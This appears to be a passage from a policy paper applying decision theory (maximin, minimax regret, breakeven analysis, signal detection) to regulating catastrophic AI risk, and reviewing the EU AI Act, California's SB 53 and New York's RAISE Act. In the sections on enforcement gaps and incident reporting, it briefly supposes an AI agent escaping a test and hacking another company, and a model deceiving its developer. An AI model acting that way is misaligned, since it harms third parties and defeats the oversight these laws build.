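Catastrophic risks from AI meet the condition about probabilities because experts' estimates of them differ so widely. Routine errors that companies can measure do not meet it. The condition about unacceptable outcomes is easy to meet for systems that might contribute to mass deaths, but hard to meet for a system that recommends films.

There is more dispute about whether an AI catastrophe is realistic. A regulator cannot require a minimum probability, because no reliable probability is available. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by other signs, such as precedents, analogies and coherence with other evidence. Tokson tries to meet this kind of test by arguing that each step towards extinction has some precedent. This argument makes catastrophe credible enough to consider, although precedents for the separate steps do not show that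 the steps will occur together.

How well maximin suits a decision also depends on how a catastrophe might happen. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on a distinction between "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event causes extinction, and "accumulative" ones, in which harms build up. Maximin suits a licensing decision that could release a system capable of causing a disaster by itself. It is harder to apply if the danger comes from thousands of individually tolerable systems, because no single licence leads to the worst case.

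The condition that the chooser cares little for the gains is the hardest to meet. Gardiner argued that the cost of stabilising the climate was large but manageable. For AI, Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, makes forgone innovation the main objection to the hundreds of AI bills that American state and local lawmakers have proposed.

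One reply, which the encyclopedia attributes to Jonathan Aldred, is that the gains can be large as long as they are of a kind that could never make up for the disaster. Many people would accept this if the choice were between faster economic growth and human survival. It is less convincing if the gains include medical treatments, since lives would then be at stake on both sides.

The amount given up also depends on the precaution. Suppose a mandatory safeguard would lower the value of full release in the licensing example from 100 to 98 if the system is harmless, but raise it from −1,900 to −100 if the system causes a catastrophe. The safeguard gives up 2 units to avoid a possible loss of 1,800, so it fits Rawls's conditions well. Once it is in place, a ban would give up another 98 units to avoid a possible loss of only 100, so the same danger can justify the safeguard without justifying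 the ban.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin against four objections, ordered from weakest to strongest. The first is that Gardiner's argument is trivial. Anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, so a principle that applies only when precautions cost almost nothing settles no real dispute. Sunstein largely accepts this. Serious climate policies raise energy prices, and serious AI rules would also be costly, so he thinks the interesting question is whether maximin makes sense when precautions are expensive.

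In the 1970s, economists objected to Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, because the rule requires turning down even a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life if the remaining chance leads to an outcome slightly worse than the alternative. Sunstein answers that the example includes probabilities, and maximin is meant for cases without them. He concedes that the objection works when analysts know that the probability of disaster is small. If they could show that it lay between 0.02% and 0.05%, acting as if disaster were certain would be extreme.

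Other economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that such cases exist. Following Savage, they hold that people's choices always reveal probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this does not show that the dogs have good evidence about strangers or traffic. Likewise, a regulator who approves an AI system acts as if the danger were below some figure, but the approval is not evidence that the figure is right.

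Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can often defend at least a probability range, such as 1% to 5%. He answers that exceptional cases do arise, and that AI may be one. But if regulators can defend a range for AI, the policy changes. In the licensing example, maxmin expected utility with a range of 0.1% to 5% leads to a staged release. Maximin over outcomes ignores that range and leads to a ban, which is more restrictive than the agency's evidence requires.

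Sunstein's own rule depends on how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and on how much the regulator gives up by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. A regulator following maximin would ban the technology, but Sunstein would allow it because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large. Maximin becomes attractive when the options differ enormously in their worst cases but not in their best cases.

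Sunstein's rule needs no probabilities, but it needs estimates of how much better or worse some outcomes are than others. It also does not settle the hardest AI decisions, where both the worst case and the forgone gains may be enormous. Sunstein still concludes that strong protection against AI is reasonable if catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may sometimes mean too much precaution. His conclusion goes further than his rule supports, since strong measures could mean giving up very large gains.

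### What breakeven analysis can settle

Regulators can sometimes avoid choosing a decision rule. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say which figures in that range are more likely. The benefits exceed the costs by at least $50 million, so the government should adopt the regulation. This method is called breakeven analysis. The regulator works out how large the benefits must be to cover the costs, then checks whether the evidence puts them above that level.

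The same method can produce a breakeven probability. Suppose an AI safety rule costs $100 million and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $50 billion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the disaster by at least

$100 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.2 percentage points

Experts who cannot agree on the exact reduction may still agree that it is larger than the breakeven figure. But if their estimates run from 0.01 to 2 percentage points, that figure falls inside the range, and the analysis cannot show whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

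It fails completely when the range has no useful limits. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs could be anything from nothing to $900 billion or more, perhaps including human extinction, and whose benefits have a similar range. Because the two ranges overlap so widely, a regulator cannot tell whether the costs or the benefits are larger. Regulators considering the most powerful AI systems may be in this position.

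### When a ban could also end in catastrophe

A ban is worth 0 in the licensing example, but a less careful rival abroad might release a similar system and cause the catastrophe anyway. Suppose this country loses 2,000 units in such a catastrophe whatever its regulator does, and that only one catastrophe can happen.

| What happens | Allow | Staged release | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 100 | 60 | 0 |
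| The licensed system is dangerous | −1,900 | −440 | 0 |
| A rival's system causes a catastrophe | −1,900 | −1,940 | −2,000 |

The worst outcomes are now −1,900 for full release, −1,940 for a staged release and −2,000 for a ban. Maximin therefore selects full release, because a country that suffers the catastrophe whichever policy it chooses is slightly better off if it has also had the benefits. If the rival's catastrophe killed everyone, those benefits would no longer count, so all three worst cases would be equal and maximin would not rank one above another.

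A strong precautionary principle does no better. If it forbids any policy that might lead to catastrophe, it forbids all three. This is Sunstein's best-known criticism of strong precaution. Regulating and declining to regulate both create risks, so anyone who applies the principle consistently can do neither.

Pressure from rivals already seems to affect AI companies' behaviour. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, an essay from the University of Texas, says many American companies largely abandoned the precautionary assurances they gave in 2023, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a new model in early 2025. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* raises another concern, arguing that a global pause would make long-term stagnation more likely.

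According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the precautionary principle, since most versions apply only to severe threats and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Catriona McKinnon makes a similar point about the climate. Unnecessary precautions waste money that could be better spent, but failing to take necessary ones could make survival on Earth very difficult. If the same is true of AI, the prospect of lost benefits should not stop a government from acting. But McKinnon's comparison assumes that the precautions work, and the rival in the table makes that doubtful.

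Another answer is to replace maximin with minimax regret, which Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke proposed as a precautionary rule in 1993. In the table, the maximum regret is 1,900 for allowing the system, 440 for a staged release and 100 for a ban. The rival's catastrophe hardly affects the result, because the three policies fare almost equally badly if it happens. The regulator therefore chooses the ban because of the difference it could make if the domestic system is the dangerous one.

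Sven Ove Hansson rejects this proposal, using the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, or it might fail and also harm the animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, in which the lake dies and the animals suffer, so he would not add it.

Minimax regret gives a more sensible answer in the AI example, since a regulator should pay most attention to outcomes it can influence. But it does not always favour restriction. If a ban might leave the country without protection from a pandemic that causes a loss of 3,000 units, the ban could have the largest regret.

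*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) argues that Gardiner's principle is attractive because it seems to spare governments from weighing one risk against another, but that it can do so only if the precautions are cheap and safe. Rawls also imagined a single chooser with two well-defined options, whereas a country that adopts strict climate rules may find that its polluting industries move abroad. An AI ban has the same weakness, so a government considering one has to compare in detail the dangers of acting and of not acting.

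### When there are too many hazards

A government also faces more than one danger. Suppose officials have a list of 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and eliminating each would cost $1 billion. They also know of an industrial hazard with a 90% chance of killing 10,000 people. With a budget of $20 billion, a government that follows maximin will spend everything on the 20 catastrophes and nothing on the industrial hazard.

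With $10 billion, the government could eliminate ten of the 20 catastrophes. But if all 20 would be equally bad, the worst case would remain just as bad, so maximin gives the government no reason to eliminate any.

Sunstein uses a similar example to argue that consistent use of maximin could impoverish a society. Requiring threats to be realistic shortens the list, but may not shorten it enough. The scenario-writing procedure that Carpenter and colleagues propose would keep adding to the list, but the rough probabilities the procedure produces could help a government with a limited budget set priorities.

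### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a less extreme alternative that gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities suggest but still gives better ones some weight. For example, a cautious person might square the probability of the good outcome, so that a 99% chance counts as about 98%.

In the original licensing example, without the rival, squaring makes the regulator switch to a staged release when the chance of catastrophe reaches about 1.3% instead of 2.67%, and to a ban at about 6.2% instead of 12%. The regulator is much more cautious, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh a small enough danger.

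Buchak argues that people can reasonably differ in how much extra weight they give to bad outcomes, so a government choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown, such as future generations, should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. That assumption would support strict AI rules even if everyone agreed on the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion. But Buchak's formula requires a single probability, so a regulator who has only a range must still decide which figure to use.

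### Two kinds of mistake

Opponents of strict AI rules have the "innovation principle", which a group of European companies promoted from 2013. Under this principle, lawmakers should fully assess how any new rule will affect innovation. Its strongest form, that speculative harms should never hold back concrete benefits, mirrors super-strong precaution. Kaivanto argues that the strong forms of the two principles conflict because each rules out accepting one kind of loss in exchange for any benefit. The weak forms are compatible because each requires the regulator to consider the loss from one possible mistake.

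One mistake is to block a harmless technology, and the other is to allow a harmful one. Kaivanto compares them using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about acting on imperfect evidence. The regulator should block a system if

L > (P(harmless) × cost of wrongly blocking) ÷ (P(harmful) × cost of wrongly allowing)

where L is how many times likelier the test results are if the system is harmful than if it is harmless.

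Suppose the regulator must either allow a system or ban it. Wrongly banning it causes a loss of 100 units, wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 1,900, and the chance that it is harmful is 1%. The regulator should then ban the system only if the test results are more than 99 ÷ 19, or about 5.2, times as likely for a harmful system as for a harmless one.

If the right-hand side is extremely low, practically any result will lead the regulator to block the system, so there is no reason to wait for more evidence. Kaivanto calls this a red light and identifies it with weak precaution. If the right-hand side is extremely high, practically no result will lead to a ban, and the regulator should give a green light. In the amber range between these extremes, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. A regulatory sandbox can keep a system in this range by limiting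 how much harm a mistake could do.

The width of the amber range depends on the quality of the test. With a threshold of 5.2 and a good test, which separates harmful from harmless systems by two standard deviations, the regulator would block 57% of the harmful systems and 3% of the harmless ones. If the test separated them by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the results would almost never reach 5.2, and the regulator would approve everything. A colleague who put the chance of harm at 20% would have a threshold of about 0.2 and, using the same poor test, would block everything. Kaivanto expects this polarisation when people stop trusting science, because they then treat every test as worthless. Better AI safety tests could therefore reduce disagreement over policy, even among people who start with very different estimates.

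Under Kaivanto's approach, regulators must also count the dangers that a restriction creates. Suppose banning a harmless system might push users towards a riskier foreign product, which raises the loss assigned to a mistaken ban from 100 to 300. The threshold for a ban then rises from 5.2 to 15.6, so the regulator needs much stronger evidence.

The method works best for a specific use of AI, such as reading medical scans. Kaivanto doubts that it suits general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses and estimate the cost of a mistake in each. Interest groups will also dispute the costs and probabilities. The formula requires a prior probability of harm, so regulators can't use it without probabilities. A regulator who put that prior between 0.1% and 5% would get thresholds from about 53 down to 1.

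### Assessing rules that can change

In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) ask how a government should evaluate proposed AI rules. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis works poorly because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and some possible harms are close to existential. They consider several alternatives, including breakeven analysis and the precautionary principle, and conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution.

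They also recommend treating each rule as a "real option", an investment that its owner can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. An agency would value a rule partly for the choices it leaves open, monitor how well it works, and reopen the decision when new evidence arrives. Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, also favours measures that preserve options, because nobody can be certain how AI will develop.

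A government could, for example, require developers to report dangerous capabilities now and decide on stricter limits after seeing the reports. This is more practical than asking officials to settle the probability of catastrophe first. Compared with a ban, a reporting rule gives up few of AI's benefits and does little to help rivals, so it avoids the main objections to maximin. It may not be enough if the first dangerous release is irreversible, because the reports would then come too late. For such systems, the government has to decide before release how much benefit it is willing to lose.

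## How existing AI rules treat risks without probabilities

Governments have written AI rules without waiting for experts to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. The European Union, California and New York all have laws aimed at the most advanced AI models, and none of these laws sets a probability of disaster above which a developer must act. The laws rely mostly on things officials can check, such as how much computing power a developer used or whether it has published a safety plan. The developer usually has to make the harder judgement of how much danger is acceptable.

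### How the EU AI Act defines risk

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). EU product-safety law defines it almost identically (European Union Agency for Railways, *Risk*). This definition suits products such as toasters, because manufacturers have records of how often toasters catch fire. The Act also applies it to dangers that have no such record. A danger can count as a risk even if nobody knows its probability, so the term covers ambiguity as well as what Knight called risk.

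The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it can spread widely. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because many people use the model or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum probability or number of deaths. It also does little to cover kinds of harm that nobody has imagined, since these are not reasonably foreseeable.

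### Why computing power decides which models count

A regulator has to choose which models to examine before it knows how dangerous they are. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes computing power as only one approximation of what a model can do, and accepts that people may understand the model's full abilities better after release. Computing power is useful because developers know the figure early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that they have to plan and reserve it before training starts, so they can tell the Commission's AI Office in advance that a model will cross the threshold.

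The EU and California measure the computing power used to train a model instead of estimating its danger, on the assumption that danger rises with computing power. Neither derives its threshold from a probability of harm. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but is not a "frontier model" in California, where the threshold is 10²⁶.

The assumption also weakens as developers become more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, and would fall below the EU threshold while being just as dangerous. To address this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate individual models below it. In July 2025, the threshold still covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances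 AI Safety* (2025).

### Who decides what danger is acceptable

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to identify the systemic risks, write scenarios for each, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer then compares the results with limits it has set itself, and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

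The estimates do not have to be numbers. One example in the code is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". A developer could use "unlikely" for a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and a rival could use it for a 5% chance. Their reports would look the same, even though in the licensing example 0.1% supports a full release and 5% supports a staged one.

The limits mostly concern what a model can do, which is easier to test than how likely someone is to misuse it. Each developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for errors in the assessment. For example, a developer might require stronger safeguards for any model that scores 70% or more on a test of virology skills. If a new model scores 62%, but the developer thinks the test may underestimate its ability by up to 10 points, the developer treats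 the score as 72% and applies the safeguards.

This is close to maxmin, because the developer acts on the worst score in a plausible range. But the developer also chooses the tier, which determines how much danger it accepts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that developers must fix their limits in advance, which stops them from relaxing their standards when a release is imminent. They can still revise their safety frameworks, but they must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

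The code mentions the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but the only consequence is that developers should consider trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks. The code is more precautionary in requiring developers to explain to the AI Office, before release, why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. This puts a burden of proof on the developer, as strong versions of the principle do, although the developer sets the standard of proof.

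Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### Delays, new bans and enforcement in Europe

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance too expensive. The lawmakers did not claim that these systems were safer than previously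 thought. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* keeps the same definitions of risk and systemic risk.

The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They apply to systems built for this purpose and to systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

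The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect general-purpose models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts on 2 August 2027.

These powers may have a gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. If an AI agent escaped from a test at that stage and hacked another company, the rules for general-purpose models might not apply, even though this is when people know least about a model.

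### Catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets precise thresholds for severity but describes probability only vaguely. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

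The law does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material". If a developer puts the annual chance of a $1 billion cyberattack at 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 million a year, which may or may not qualify. The severity threshold is also low compared with the disasters in most surveys of AI risk, and closer to the smaller disasters that the LEAP experts thought more likely than not by 2050.

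California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can make compliance easier by promising less. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a risk that European law may not cover. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

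Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if someone gets hurt. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that legislators narrowed several categories this way before passing the bill. If a model escaped its developer's control without injuring anyone, the incident would usually count only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to learn about an ambiguous danger, because near misses can provide evidence before a disaster happens.

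New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned some key definitions with California's. The largest developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and Davis Polk adds that developers must report safety incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which could specify more precisely the dangers that developers must control.

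The amendments also changed which developers the law covers, replacing thresholds based on the cost of computing power with a $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it indicates danger even less reliably than computing power does. A company with $400 million in revenue could build a model as capable as a larger company's and avoid the heaviest duties. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may eventually pose catastrophic risks, which may require another law.

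### The decision rules these devices resemble

None of these laws names a decision rule, but each of their main devices resembles one and either avoids or hides a judgement about probability.

| Device | Example | Closest decision rule | Judgement about probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | EU ban on AI-generated child abuse material | Maximin, if the odds of harm are unknown | Avoids estimating how often each system would cause harm |
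| Computing-power trigger | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Expected utility with a rough guess at the danger | Hides the assumption that more computing power means more danger |
| Capability limit with a safety margin | EU code | Maxmin, applied to test results | Avoids estimating how likely people are to misuse an ability |
| Disclosure | Safety frameworks in California and New York | Bewley's model, with release as the status quo | Leaves the developer to decide what chance of harm is acceptable |
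| Testing | EU code | Expected utility, with the option to learn first | Hides the chance that a test misses a danger |
| Incident reports | California's 15-day rule | A real option to tighten the rules later | Hides the assumption that early incidents will be small enough to learn from |
| Staged duties or access | Stronger safeguards at higher capability tiers | Maxmin or expected utility, depending on the estimates | Hides the probability at which each stage should begin |

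The matches between regulatory measures and decision rules are loose, because several decision rules can justify the same measure. Maximin could justify a ban on child abuse material, but so could expected utility, since the harm is well established and the ban would restrict lawful uses only slightly.

The EU's regulatory sandboxes resemble the limited releases in the economic models described earlier, except that the regulator in those models caps how widely a developer can release a system. Under the Act, a sandbox lets developers test a system under supervision for a limited time, and nothing in the definition caps the number of users when a developer releases a system outside a sandbox.

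### The federal position in the United States

There were more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order's stated aim is to have one such standard instead of "50 discordant State ones".

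When federal agencies propose major rules, they follow *Circular A-4* (2003), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It tells them to estimate the probabilities of outcomes where they can, and to present several scenarios without probabilities where the science is too uncertain. It also warns that worst-case estimates are usually inadequate because an agency cannot calculate expected net benefits from them. If an agency cannot put a value on important benefits, it can use breakeven analysis. The default is therefore expected value, which would be hard to reconcile with maxmin.

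A 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis, added advice on allowing for people's aversion to risk, which is different from aversion to ambiguity. In January 2025 Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text. Neither version binds state legislatures. Agencies analyse only the rules they propose, so the procedure requires them to justify regulating AI but not leaving it unregulated.

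Some campaigners want the opposite policy, a halt to developing the most advanced AI. Unless they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, their case resembles maximin and is open to the objections in the previous section.

### Why a law does not reveal an attitude to ambiguity

Differences between European and American AI rules do not by themselves establish that Europe is averse to ambiguity and Washington is not. Suppose three legislatures each require a staged release in the licensing example. The first follows maxmin and accepts a range of 0.1% to 5% for the chance of catastrophe. The second maximises expected utility and believes the chance is 4%. The third believes it is 1%, which favours full release, but its voters are afraid of AI. All three could pass the same law even though only the first is averse to ambiguity.

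Lax rules are just as hard to interpret. A government may allow AI because it thinks the danger is small, because AI companies have lobbied it, or because it expects a rival country to build the same systems. In the previous section's example of a foreign rival, even a government that followed maximin chose full release.

The history of the RAISE Act shows several of these influences. New York's legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened a veto unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's, then negotiated a compromise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.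 The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the softer approach to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties. A lawyer interviewed in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* described the law as a response to public concern about catastrophe.

Laws do not reliably reveal governments' attitudes to ambiguity. Reading them that way would imply that New York became markedly less averse to ambiguity in nine months, and bargaining is a much simpler explanation for the change. New York also copied much of California's law, so the two laws are not independent evidence of how governments respond to unknown odds.

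Better evidence of ambiguity aversion would be a government tightening its rules when experts' estimates spread further apart but their average stayed the same. None of the changes described here fits that pattern. Europe delayed its high-risk rules because standards were late, and it added new bans because people were already using AI to abuse others.

### The same institutions on the environment and AI

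Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* avoids some of these differences by comparing the EU's environmental law with its AI law, which come from the same institutions. Through the precautionary principle, EU environmental policy formally treats scientific uncertainty as a possible reason to act. Amodio argues that EU AI policy instead treats uncertainty as a temporary problem that better data and technical standards will solve. The European Parliament called for a precautionary approach to AI in 2020, but Amodio finds only one explicitly precautionary measure in the final AI Act, its ban on systems that pose unacceptable risks.

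The 2026 bans do not fit that description well, because they address harm that is already widespread. The code of practice mentions precaution, but it is voluntary and draws little from the principle. Amodio's broader contrast therefore holds up reasonably well, at least for what the legal texts contain. It is evidence against the idea that EU institutions treat unknown odds the same way in every subject.

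The comparison cannot show that these institutions are less averse to ambiguity about AI, because other factors could explain the difference. The EU's treaties require environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle, whereas lawmakers based the AI Act largely on their power to regulate the single market. Environmental regulators have also had decades to learn from past mistakes. Amodio describes intense lobbying over the AI Act and notes that industry has more staff and money than civil society groups on the committees that write the Act's technical standards. Officials may also think AI is less dangerous than pollution, or that its benefits are larger.
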